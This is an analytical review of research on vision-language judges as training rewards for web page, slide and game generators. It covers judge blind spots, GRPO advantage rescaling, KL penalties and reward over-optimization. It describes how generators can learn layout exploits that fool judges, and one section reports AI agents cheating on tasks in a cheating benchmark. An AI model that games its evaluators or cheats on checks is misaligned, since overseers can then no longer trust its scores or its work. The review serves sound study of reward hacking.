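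Layout defects were also harder than garbled text and broken icons for 11 of the 13 systems. Chen and colleagues explain that a garbled word is plainly abnormal, while a plausible layout varies from app to app. They report that judges typically mistake a compact but correct design for a misaligned one, or miss a slightly displaced element because the screen still looks plausible, but they do not say how often either happens. Adding a separate step that checks each screen for defects raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall over all defect types from 36% to 61% without retraining. This again suggests that a general-purpose model misses faults it could recognize with more specific direction.

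### Scores that don't fall, and scores that rise for no good reason

Drawing a box around a fault is harder than giving a score, so perhaps a judge could lower its score for a fault it cannot locate. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested this on outputs other than web pages in *Seeing Isn't Believing*. Their benchmark, FOCUS, contains more than 4,000 outputs with a deliberate error. Some are written answers about an image, and others are generated images with a wrong object, position, proportion or piece of text. People checked that each error should lower the score. Four judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, then evaluated the original and the damaged version.

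For generated images, the results depended strongly on what the researchers asked the judge to do:

| Task for the judge | Errors that left the verdict unaffected |
|---|---|
| Score one image | 46% to 55% |
| Score one image separately on several named qualities | 33% to 47% |
| Pick the better of two images | 32% to 36% |
| Compare two images on several named qualities | 18% to 26% |

A single overall score was among the least sensitive methods, and both ReLook and BoT-GRPO use this form of reward during training. In some cases the judge mentioned the error in its written explanation but didn't lower the score.

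Comparing two images makes a judge more sensitive to real errors, but also more likely to prefer one of two equally good images. Khan and colleagues also made edits that should not affect quality. When the judge compared images on named qualities, only 11% to 19% of these edits left its verdict unchanged, against 43% to 60% when it scored each image separately on a similar list of qualities.

A change unrelated to quality can even raise a score. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) altered 500 generated pictures by brightening them, adding black borders, drawing boxes around objects, or printing the original instruction across the image. None of these changes made the pictures match their descriptions better. Eight judges then rated how well each picture matched its description.

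Printing the instruction on the picture was the most reliable trick, raising average scores for every judge in every category. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a smaller model related to ReLook's judge, the increase was between 6% and 13%. Drawing boxes around objects had a larger but less consistent effect. It raised GPT-4o's average for indoor scenes by 80%, from 1.14 to 2.05, but lowered some other judges' scores. Many of the original averages were very low, so small changes can look large as percentages.

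Warning GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes that do not affect the match with the description did little to help. Hwang and colleagues found that black borders raised its scores by 10.4% with the ordinary prompt and by 10.1% with the warning. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the increase to 7.4%.

A web page generator could make all of these changes with ordinary code. It could repeat the user's request in a large heading, outline every card, or put a dark margin around the content. However, the judges in this study are now old models, and they rated whether a picture matched its description, not whether a layout was sound. A heading that repeats the request may also be appropriate on a web page. The study shows that surface features can change a judge's score, but not that these features would raise a layout reward.

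### More reasoning gives mixed results

Several of these studies also tested whether judges improve when they reason longer before answering. Sun and colleagues ran gpt-6.1-sol at five levels of effort and Gemini 4 Argon at three, on 138 of their screenshots. No level was clearly better than the default. At the highest level, gpt-6.1-sol took 70 seconds per page instead of 14 and had an F1 score of 0.22, compared with 0.19 in both runs at medium effort.

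That difference is smaller than the variation between identical runs. Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.33 in one run and 0.25 in another with the same pages, prompt, and default setting. A single score from one of these judges is noisy as well as incomplete.

Extra reasoning can improve perception in some models, but it doesn't reliably remove blind spots. Khan and colleagues found that it helped when judges scored written answers about images. It did not consistently help with generated images, and it generally made comparisons worse. In DiffSpot, the reasoning version of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 28.3% overall, while the ordinary version scored 15.9%. Reasoning made no difference for the 30-billion-parameter model.

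### Why judges can still rank pages well

Judges look much more capable on OwlEye, a collection of 600 real Android screenshots, half of them with display faults such as overlapping text or missing images. Gemini 4 Argon reached an F1 of 0.86, compared with the 0.67 it would have got by flagging every screen. It flagged 96% of the faulty screens and 28% of the normal ones.

Part of the difference from ScreenProof is that on OwlEye the judge only has to decide whether a screen has a fault, and isn't marked down for putting the box in the wrong place. The even split between faulty and normal screens also makes false alarms a smaller share of the judge's reports than they would be if faults were rarer. If only 100 of 1,000 pages had a fault and the same rates applied, Gemini 4 Argon would correctly flag 96 pages and wrongly flag 252, so nearly three-quarters of its reports would be wrong.

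The results on planted faults carry over to real screens to some extent. Across 21 judges and variants, the rank correlation between ScreenProof's real screens and OwlEye was 0.91 for false alarms and 0.58 for F1 scores.

Some evidence suggests that judges can also help improve pages overall. In *UI2CodeN*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce screenshots as front-end code. They report that a vision-language judge's scores matched human preferences better than CLIP scores did. But they describe the judge's absolute scores as noisy and sensitive to prompt wording, so they based the reward on how often each page won against others in its group. Their judge could also compare each page with the target design, which is easier than judging a page on its own.

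These findings are compatible with the many missed faults, because a judge can form a general impression of a page from its colours, content, images and overall arrangement without knowing exactly what is wrong. In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?*, An, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both detecting and locating flaws in posters and other graphic designs. They altered professional designs and had people decide which changes made them worse. GPT-5 was right in 73% of its yes-or-no verdicts on whether a design had a given kind of flaw. When it had to draw a box around the flaw, its average IoU was just under 0.20, even though it had also received a file describing the design's layout.

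A judge can be quite unreliable on individual pages and still agree with people about which generator is better, because averaging over many prompts reduces the effect of its errors. Suppose one generator writes the better page for every prompt, but the judge picks that page only 60% of the time. If its errors are independent, a majority vote over 100 prompts picks the better generator about 97% of the time.

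Averaging cancels only random errors, though. A judge that never penalizes touching letters will miss them on all 100 pages. It may still correctly rank two generators that differ in colour, content and overall arrangement, but scoring more pages won't help it distinguish generators that differ only in letter spacing.

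## How training turns a judge's errors into habits

A fault that the judge misses can have three outcomes during training. The mildest is that the fault persists. If pages with touching letters score the same as pages with normal letters, the score does not push the generator to avoid touching letters. A model that made this mistake on one page in ten before training will probably still do so afterwards.

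A fault can also become more common as a side effect of something the judge rewards. Suppose the judge gives higher scores to pages with large headings. As the generator makes its headings larger, more of them run past the edge of their box, even though the overflow itself adds nothing to the score.

In the worst case, training reinforces a fault because the fault makes the page look better to the judge. A row of cards, such as the product boxes in an online shop, looks tidy when all the cards have the same height. The generator can do this with two CSS rules that fix the height and hide any text that doesn't fit. The row is then even, but some descriptions stop mid-sentence.

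Repairing the fault on a finished page and rescoring the page would help tell these cases apart. Repairing the touching letters or the overflowing heading would barely change the score, while letting the cards grow to fit their text would lower it.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO to natural selection. In the simplest version of its model, outputs are either good or bad, and the class with the higher average advantage becomes more common. Touching letters persist because pages with and without them have the same average advantage. Overflowing headings and clipped cards spread because pages with them score higher on average.

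### When a shortcut pays

A simple calculation shows when a judge that catches some faults will still reinforce one. It is an illustration, not a measured result. Let $g$ be the number of points that a shortcut adds by making the page look more polished, and $c$ the number of points that the judge takes off when it reports a fault. Let $q$ be the chance of a report on a page with the fault, and $f$ the chance of a report on a clean page. On average the shortcut changes a page's score by $g - qc$, while the clean version loses $fc$ to false alarms. The shortcut pays when

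$$g - qc > -fc, \qquad \text{or} \qquad g > (q - f)\,c$$

Suppose clipped cards add half a point for polish ($g = 0.5$), a reported fault subtracts two points ($c = 2$), and the judge reports a fault on 40% of pages with clipped cards ($q = 0.4$). If the judge never reports a fault on a clean page, clipping loses 0.8 points on average and gains 0.5, so training discourages it. Now suppose the judge also reports a fault on 20% of clean pages. This could easily happen, because cards that grow to fit their text have uneven heights, which a judge may flag as a misaligned row. The effective penalty for clipping then falls to 0.4 points, less than the 0.5 gained, so training favors it.

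Only the difference between $q$ and $f$ matters, so ten extra false alarms per hundred clean pages do as much harm as ten extra misses per hundred faulty ones. This applies only to false alarms that affect the clean version in particular. If the judge reports nonexistent faults at random on 20% of all pages, it also flags some of the clipped pages by accident. Then $q$ rises to 0.52, the effective penalty is 0.64 points, and the shortcut still scores lower on average than the clean version.

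The difference $q - f$ is Youden's index. In the model of Rad and colleagues, which has no term for polish, the sign of the index alone determines the direction of learning. Training reduces a fault if the judge reports faulty outputs more often than clean ones, and spreads it if the judge reports clean ones more often. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs, deliberately corrupting the test results, and its accuracy rose or fell as predicted. When a shortcut also adds polish, the index must exceed $g/c$ for training to reduce the shortcut. In the card example, $g/c$ is 0.25.

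Real judges can be well above or below such a threshold. On the OwlEye screenshots, $q - f$ was 0.68 for Gemini 4 Argon, so with $c = 2$ a shortcut would have to add more than 1.36 points to outweigh the expected penalty. The same judge almost never found spacing errors of about one pixel, so nearly any gain in polish would be enough to outweigh the penalty for those. The penalty $c$ can also be zero, since judges in the FOCUS experiments sometimes mentioned an error without lowering the score.

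### How GRPO enlarges small differences

A shortcut that raises a page's score only slightly can still have a large effect on an update. Suppose four pages score 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.1. The average is 7.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so GRPO gives the first three pages an advantage of about −0.58 and the last one +1.73. If the last page had scored 10 instead of 7.1, the advantages would be the same.

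Random differences of this size largely cancel out over many prompts, but if the judge gives 0.1 more to every page with even cards, the updates all push the generator toward even cards.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute a failure in image generation to what they call "illusory advantage". The scoring models they studied gave very similar scores to similar images, and GRPO rescaled the small differences into strong updates. With UnifiedReward, the score kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated. Replacing the scores with win rates from pairwise comparisons reduced the problem considerably, but it also changed the judge's task, so the result doesn't show how much of the drift came from the rescaling and how much from the original judges' preferences.

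When the judge can't distinguish the pages, any other part of the reward determines the update. In ReLook, a page 20 tokens over the length threshold keeps 99% of its visual score. If eight pages tie visually and one is 20 tokens too long, that page gets an advantage of about −2.65, the same penalty it would get for failing to render.

The rescaling also limits what a developer can achieve by raising the penalty $c$. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proves that an advantage in a group of $K$ outputs can't fall below $-(K-1)/\sqrt{K}$, or about −2.5 for a group of eight. This differs from the −2.65 in the examples above because the paper uses a slightly different standard deviation. Suppose four of eight pages clip their text, and the judge catches only one and deducts a huge number of points. The other seven pages all get an advantage of about +0.35, including the three with the same fault.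 Training on the group still discourages clipping overall, but an even larger deduction would add almost nothing to that effect.

If all the scores tie, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update, regardless of how many outputs were wrong (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026). Ties can become more common as training goes on. In *PAPO* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-7B with pass-or-fail rewards, the share of outputs with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%.

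*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups whose outputs are all correct or all incorrect and generates more until the batch is full. This saves computation on mathematics problems, where the checker is reliable. With a visual judge, the same filter would discard groups whose scores tie because the judge has a blind spot, and keep groups whose scores differ only because of noise.

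### What a KL penalty does

Even a group with tied scores can change the generator, as Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, notes, because many versions of GRPO include a second term that doesn't depend on the scores. This is the KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the starting model. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs differ. Training then maximizes

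$$\text{average reward} - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the current generator, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached the exact optimum, the probability of a page $y$ with reward $r$ would be

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r/\beta}$$

Two pages with the same reward therefore keep their original relative odds, which explains the persistent fault. A page with a higher reward becomes more likely, by an amount that depends on $\beta$. In the card example with false alarms, clipping text raises the reward by a net 0.1 points. If 10% of the starting model's pages clip their text and the pages are otherwise equal, the share of clipped pages at the optimum is about 23% with $\beta = 0.1$, 45% with $\beta = 0.05$, and almost 100% with $\beta = 0.01$. These figures ignore GRPO's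 rescaling, which changes the effective size of the reward.

A KL penalty can slow the spread of a shortcut but can't reverse it, and it also slows real improvements. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as the most common protection against reward hacking. Some training teams leave it out. *DAPO* omits it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, but it also uses a rule that checks the final answer instead of a learned judge. The case for dropping the penalty is weaker when the reward comes from a judge with known blind spots.

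### Random and systematic errors

Rad and colleagues' model assumes that errors are random, so every faulty output has the same chance of escaping detection. Such errors slow training but don't change its outcome, provided Youden's index is positive. A generator can learn to cause a judge's errors only if they follow a pattern.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the difference on arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a close relative of GRPO, and introduced different errors into the program that checked the answers:

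| Error in the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Slower progress, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close enough | Progress stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Progress stops early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

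The two trigger words had different effects because the models mostly added "Certainly" to otherwise correct reasoning, whereas with "python" they began to write Python-like code followed by an invented result. In further tests with three-word phrases, the outcome depended mainly on how often a phrase appeared before training and whether it tended to accompany correct answers. Among phrases that went with wrong answers, common ones caused a collapse and rare ones usually disappeared.

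By analogy, a decorative gradient that the judge scores highly could slow further progress but leave the layout intact. Clipped text is more dangerous because it conflicts with the page's purpose. The danger would also depend on how common clipping is before training. No one has repeated the experiment with web pages, where the score has many levels and a page can have several faults at once.

A judge's error rate before training doesn't fully predict the result of training. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept near misses either on both sides of the correct answer or on only one side. The one-sided checker made fewer errors at the start but led to worse accuracy, especially for OLMo3-7B, apparently because it pushed all the answers in the same direction.

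Comparing several outputs for the same prompt doesn't remove systematic errors either. Xin examined about 25,000 groups of eight mathematics answers and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within a group. At that correlation, eight answers give about as much information about the errors as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may come from differences in prompt difficulty. Pages written by the same generator for the same prompt probably also share faults, though this hasn't been measured.

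### From one prompt to many

A shortcut becomes a habit when the generator uses it whatever the prompt. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how this happens in a model small enough for them to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model had about 100,000 parameters and learned 64 single-digit multiplications. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong one. The researchers kept the total number of errors the same but varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

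Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same wrong answer, the average after training was 16%. This happens because all the problems use the same parameters, so accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes it more likely on all of them, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When Li, Pandey and Chen gave each problem separate parameters, the pattern disappeared.

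The rise to 16% is not firm evidence of amplification, because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56% and their median was 11%, below the starting level. But at a higher learning rate, all ten runs ended well above where they began. At every learning rate where training worked, errors were more frequent when more problems shared the same wrong answer.

If generators behave similarly, the most dangerous blind spots are those that apply to many kinds of page. On a page for a gym, a recipe collection or an online shop, a generator can hide text that doesn't fit, and if the judge misses this on all of them, each prompt strengthens the same habit. If the judge misses clipped text only on dark pages, penalties on light pages may suppress the habit on dark pages too. The toy experiment also suggests that the choice of which errors to fix first matters, because two corrections that removed the same number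 of checker errors could lead to final accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart.

### Over-optimized rewards

The tendency of a flawed reward to become less reliable as training pushes it higher has a longer history. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it for written answers. Human ratings were too expensive, so a model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters. Smaller models learned from its preferences and supplied the training reward. As training raised the smaller model's score, the larger model's score first rose and then fell. The curve closely followed

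$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $R$ is the true score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks when $\log d = a/b - 1$. After that, further training makes the answers worse even though the reward keeps rising.

Random noise in a judge's scores can explain why true quality rises less than the scores do, but not why it falls. If each score is the true quality plus independent noise, selecting high scores partly selects lucky ones. When quality and noise are normally distributed and vary equally, only half of any gain in score is real. True quality still rises, so Gao and colleagues concluded that a fall needs another explanation, such as a different kind of noise or errors that become important only after the model has moved far from its starting point.

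They also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, the penalty did not improve the true score, although they warned that this could depend on the training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds that the useful distance depends on how many human comparisons the reward model learned from. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number, so going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about a quarter. A general-purpose vision-language model with a written prompt has no equivalent number, so a web page team can't use the formula to decide when to stop training.

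The clearest example with a vision-language judge comes from robot control. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a nut-assembly task. The judge watched a video of each attempt and returned 1 for success or 0 for failure, and the arm learned only from this reward. The reward rose during training, but the true success rate stayed at zero across five runs. The simulator's record of true outcomes showed that the judge often returned 1 too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

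This is direct evidence that training can exploit a vision-language judge's mistakes, but the robot's task differs from page design. If a robot earns the reward for half a task, training gives it no incentive to finish. Web page rewards have more levels, and a page with clipped cards can improve in other respects, so a complete failure like this is less likely. But a small decline in layout could be harder to detect, because the page as a whole may still be getting better.

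Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking attributes such failures to three causes. The reward compresses many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can get the same score. Training then favors whatever raises that number most easily. If the judge is also updated, it and the generator can adapt to each other and keep their shared blind spots. The last cause doesn't apply to systems such as ReLook, whose judge stays fixed during training. The survey treats reward hacking as more or less inevitable, but the arithmetic experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which errors the judge makes.

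### Why this is different from deliberate cheating

The term "reward hacking" also covers AI agents that break the rules of a task. The security company Gray Swan measures this in 25 scenarios where an agent can cheat instead of doing the work as instructed. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, and models from several other companies in more than 10%.

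A layout exploit can develop without any decision to exploit the judge, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever the high-scoring pages had in common. A card that clips its text looks the same whether the clipping is an ordinary mistake or the result of thousands of updates that favoured it. A generator can follow every instruction it understands and still produce more clipped cards.

A model with a low cheating rate on an agent benchmark may therefore still produce layout exploits, and clipped cards on its web pages don't show that it is dishonest. The two problems can still share a cause, since Gray Swan also says that agents often learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing a check. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that simple shortcuts can develop into a general strategy of gaming evaluators, but their evidence comes from tasks other than page layout.

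## What happened to layout in training runs with visual judges

Several teams have trained generators on visual judges' scores and published before-and-after results. Most checked the outcome with a vision-language model, which can miss the same flaws as the judge used in training. In *AeSlides*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2026) also measured the layout itself, so their runs are the best available evidence on whether such training improves or damages layout.

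They worked with presentation slides written in HTML. A browser lays out slides and web pages in the same way, but a slide has a required shape, 16 units wide for every 9 high. The generator receives a request, background material and the slides so far, and writes the next slide. Pan and colleagues concentrated on four faults:

- a wrong aspect ratio, usually because too much content makes the slide too tall
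- large empty areas
- collisions, where elements overlap, spill out of their containers or run off the slide
- imbalance, where the content sits too far to one side

### How well the judges found the faults

Six annotators with experience in slide design labelled about 2,000 slides. Three OpenAI models then rated slides from this collection for each fault, with the criteria written out in the prompt. On wrong aspect ratios, GPT-5.2 had an F1 score of 0.24, below the 0.58 that flipping a coin would score. It accepted nearly every slide, including some that were almost square.

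The coin makes this result look worse than it is, because F1 depends heavily on how often a detector reports a fault. A coin can reach 0.58 only if about 69% of the slides have the fault. At that rate, a detector that flagged every slide would score 0.82 without looking at any of them. AUC is a fairer measure. It is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen faulty slide as worse than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.50 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The last row of the table is for measurements that a script takes from the rendered slide:

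| Detector | Aspect ratio | Empty areas | Collisions | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Measurements | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

By this measure, GPT-5.2 is still close to chance on aspect ratio but is useful on the other three faults. Asking the models to reason first, or to answer yes or no instead of giving a score, did not make them more accurate.

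The two cheaper models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, did little better than guessing on collisions, the layout problem that matters most for web pages. Pan and colleagues used these two models as training judges and ruled out GPT-5.2 as too expensive. They estimated that rating 50,000 slides, slightly more than one training run needs, would cost about $200 with GPT-5.2, $30 with GPT-5-mini and $6 with GPT-5-nano.

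### What training did to the slides

The generator was GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model already trained on many slides. Pan and colleagues trained it further with a version of GRPO on about 5,700 prompts, with eight slides per prompt and a KL penalty. In the visual runs, the judge received an image of the slide and gave one overall score from 0 to 5. Its prompt listed all four faults, with instructions to penalize them heavily, so an incomplete prompt can't explain what the judge missed.

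For comparison, they also ran the same two judges on the slide's HTML code instead of its picture, and trained two generators on the script's measurements. One of those two runs added the four measurements together. The other rescaled each measurement separately within its group, so that no single one dominated the update. In the table, lower numbers are better for empty areas, collisions and imbalance:

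| Training reward | Slides within 5% of 16:9 | Empty areas | Collisions | Imbalance | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36% | 0.059 | 0.126 | 1.545 | 3.31 |
| GPT-5-nano, code | 55% | 0.084 | 0.146 | 1.921 | – |
| GPT-5-nano, picture | 37% | 0.100 | 0.167 | 1.914 | – |
| GPT-5-mini, code | 64% | 0.053 | 0.161 | 1.754 | 3.31 |
| GPT-5-mini, picture | 45% | 0.049 | 0.106 | 1.472 | 3.35 |
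| Measurements, added | 75% | 0.032 | 0.087 | 1.071 | 3.44 |
| Measurements, rescaled separately | 85% | 0.033 | 0.072 | 1.111 | 3.56 |

Training on GPT-5-nano's judgments of the images made the layout worse. The collision score rose by about a third, from 0.126 to 0.167, the empty-area score rose by about 70%, and the imbalance score rose by 24%. The share of slides with the right shape hardly changed.

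With GPT-5-mini as the judge, all four measures improved, but only slightly. The collision score fell by 16% and the imbalance score by 5%. The pictures helped, since training with the same judge reading only the code produced a generator with more collisions than the starting model. Code was better than pictures for aspect ratio, probably because a slide's dimensions are often written there as numbers.

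The human ratings are unusually relevant because the raters had experience in slide design, were asked specifically about layout, and did not know which model had made each slide. But a rise from 3.31 to 3.35 is very small. Pan and colleagues tested whether their best generator's lead over the others was statistically significant, but not whether the GPT-5-mini run's improvement on the starting model was.

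The measured rewards did much better, although part of their advantage may not carry over to web pages. The annotators said that a wrong aspect ratio affected their overall judgement more than any other fault, but an ordinary web page has no correct height, so a web page generator can't gain anything by fixing its aspect ratio. The results for collisions are a better guide for web pages. The measured rewards also had exploits, which Pan and colleagues closed by changing how the script measured the slides.

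### Was the GPT-5-mini run reward hacking?

Pan and colleagues report signs of reward hacking in the run trained on GPT-5-mini's judgments of the pictures. Compared with the run trained on the sum of the measurements, it did worse on all four layout measures and in the human ratings, but GPT-5-mini gave it a higher average score (4.754 against 4.729).

This is thin evidence. The lead is 0.025 points on a five-point scale, and the other measured run, which never trained on GPT-5-mini's scores, did better on them (4.771) than the run that did. More importantly, the GPT-5-mini run improved on the starting model by every layout measure. Its score and its slides both improved a little, which doesn't fit the definition of reward hacking.

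The sizes of the two gains are a weaker hint that the claim is true. In GPT-5-mini's own run, its score rose by 0.100 over the starting model and the human rating rose by 0.040. When the generator trained on the added measurements, GPT-5-mini's score rose by 0.075 and the human rating by 0.121. The first generator therefore gained more with the judge than the second did, but only a third as much with people. It may have partly learned features that GPT-5-mini rewards and people don't care about, but differences this small could also be due to chance.

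A simpler reason for the modest gains is that the judge often gave every slide in a group the same score. This happened in about 30% of the groups, which the training code discarded, compared with 0.14% when using the separately rescaled measurements. GPT-5-mini had given the starting model's slides an average of 4.65 out of 5, although people rated them 3.31, so there was little room above that to separate good slides from mediocre ones. Some of the discarded groups probably contained slides both with and without collisions.

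### A judge that disagrees with people on single slides

A stronger judge might not have solved this. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's overall scores with human ratings of the same slides and found a rank correlation of only 0.22. Agreement on the exact scores, measured by weighted kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.19. GPT-5.2 tended to score generously and to give similar scores to slides of different quality.

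GPT-5.2's average scores agreed with people much better than its individual scores did. People rated six systems built on GLM-4.7-Flash: the starting model, four of the trained ones and a system that revises its own slides. GPT-5.2 ranked them in the same order as people did, except that it swapped two systems whose human ratings differed by 0.006. This fits the earlier argument that averaging over many pages reduces the effect of a judge's random errors. GRPO doesn't get this benefit within a group, because it compares eight individual scores.

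Even with averaging, GPT-5.2 favored its own work. Pan and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 write slides for the same prompts. It gave these slides an average of 4.15, the highest of any system in the comparison, while people rated them 3.08, the lowest of the eight systems they assessed. Only 26% of the slides had the right shape, and their collision score was twice that of the starting GLM model.

### Games that worked better and looked worse

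*Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* shows a different kind of damage. It used a method called WebCatalyst to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on browser games. The team collected requests from Reddit posts about making games and trained the final generator on 640 of those requests.

An AI agent plays each game in a 1,440 by 900 pixel window, taking up to eight actions. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, receives full-page screenshots from before and after each action and scores both the action's effect and the look of the page. In a final call, the same model rates the whole game from 0 to 100, using these scores and its own notes but no screenshots.

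The team tested WebCatalyst by adding its parts one at a time. The first two columns of scores come from Cookie-Bench Mini Games, a benchmark of 156 game requests, and the last from WebGen-Bench, which has 647 tests of ordinary websites:

| Training set-up | Game aesthetics | Game functionality | Website tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.5 | 56.1 | 48.8 |
| Interacting judge alone | 71.3 | 60.5 | 52.2 |
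| Plus a visual reference from the starting model | 82.7 | 57.3 | 55.5 |
| Plus a visual reference from GPT-5.5 instead | 82.3 | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Plus extra credit for code that worked | 87.5 | 63.2 | 56.9 |

With the interacting judge alone, the games worked better but looked considerably worse. The website tests did not show this decline because they mostly check whether a page does what was requested, so a team that looked only at those scores would have concluded that training was going well.

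The team attributes the drop to a loophole in the judge. A generator can raise its score by simplifying the visuals and leaving out features, as long as a few easily checked interactions still work. They think GPT-5.6 Terra overlooks worse visuals when the game works better.

The drop may also come from the weights in the reward. Screenshot aesthetics make up 15% of the judge's score, and four qualities related to how the game works make up 60%. A page that loses 10 points on aesthetics loses 1.5 points overall, and it can win them back by gaining 2.5 points on each of the other four. Even a judge that detected every flaw would then give a higher score to an uglier game that worked slightly better. Visual stability accounts for another 15%, but a plain game can be perfectly stable. The team does not report how the judge's aesthetics score changed during this run, so it's unclear how much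 of the drop came from missed flaws and how much from the weights.

### The Visual Anchor

To stop the decline, the team added what it calls the Visual Anchor, a penalty for looking worse than a reference page. Before training, GPT-5.5 writes a game for each request, and the agent plays it in the usual way. The software then takes the best-scoring screenshot of the reference game and the best-scoring screenshot of the generator's game. A judge compares the two and returns a number $D$ from 0 to 100 for how much worse the generator's game looks. If $R$ is the score from playing the game, the reward becomes

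$$r = \frac{R - D}{100}$$

A game that scores 80 for play but looks clearly worse than the reference, with $D = 30$, gets a reward of 0.50, while one that scores 70 and looks as good as the reference gets 0.70. Training therefore favours the second game, but without the anchor it would have favoured the first.

The penalty applies only when a game looks worse than the reference. A game that looks better gets $D = 0$, the same as one that looks equally good, so extra decoration earns nothing from this part of the reward. The prompt also tells the judge not to penalize small or doubtful differences, which guards against the unfounded preferences that appeared in the FOCUS comparisons.

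With GPT-5.5's games as references, the aesthetics score recovered to 82.3, slightly above the starting model's, but the gain in functionality shrank from 4.4 points to 2.1. The starting model's own games also worked as references at first, but several measures declined later in training. Those measures stayed fairly stable with the GPT-5.5 references. The last addition, which gives more of the credit for a good game to code that ran during successful actions, improved both scores further.

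The anchor compares only the best screenshot of each game, so if the opening screen is attractive and a later one has text on top of its buttons, it adds no penalty for the later screen. The judge can still deduct points for that screen in $R$, but $R$ is the part of the reward that had already failed to protect appearance.

### How far to trust the aesthetics scores

Models also scored the aesthetics, so the fall from 81.5 to 71.3 and the recovery are not direct observations of layout. On Cookie-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B operated the games and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed the results. Both were held-out judges in the main runs, and a ten-point drop is large for an average over 156 games. But the score covers overall visual quality, so it would fall if a game lost its textures and animations, even if every element stayed in the right place.

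The team's researchers compared GPT-5.6 Terra's ratings with their own. They played more than 70 games and other pages from seven or eight models without knowing which model had made each one, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.81. This shows that the judge can rank a varied collection of pages, but not that it stays accurate on pages from a generator trained to maximize its scores.

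The quality of the judge clearly affected aesthetics and layout. The weaker judge, Qwen3.6-27B, had a correlation of 0.61 with human ratings. Training with it left the aesthetics score at 75.4, below the starting model's, even though functionality reached 62.4. With Qwen3.8-27B, whose ratings correlated with human ratings about as well as GPT-5.6 Terra's did, aesthetics ended at 83.8. In the slide experiments, layout likewise got worse with GPT-5-nano as the judge and slightly better with GPT-5-mini.

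### Two runs that report better-looking pages

Two other projects trained generators to write ordinary web pages and report clear gains from visual rewards. The table compares how the four projects presented pages to their judges, and what they used to check the layout:

| Project | Training judge | Viewport in pixels | Screenshots | Separate check of layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AeSlides, visual runs | GPT-5-mini or GPT-5-nano | 1,280 wide, height fitted to the slide | One of the whole slide | Measurements and human ratings |
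| WebCatalyst | GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,440 by 900 | Full page, before and after each action | None |
| WebGen-R1 | GPT-4o | Not given | One for each of several pages of the site | None |
| AesCoder | GPT-5 for looks, GPT-4o for interaction | Not given | One full page, plus those taken during interaction | None |

*WebGen-R1* trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write websites with several pages. The model first imitated 600 examples from GPT-4.1, which raised its average visual score from 2.73 to about 3.24 out of 5. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 3.94. The share of sites that rendered also rose, from about 31% to 96%, but that can't by itself explain the higher visual score, because the average must cover only sites that rendered. If failed sites had counted as zero, the working ones would have needed to average nearly 9 at the start, which is above the maximum of 5.

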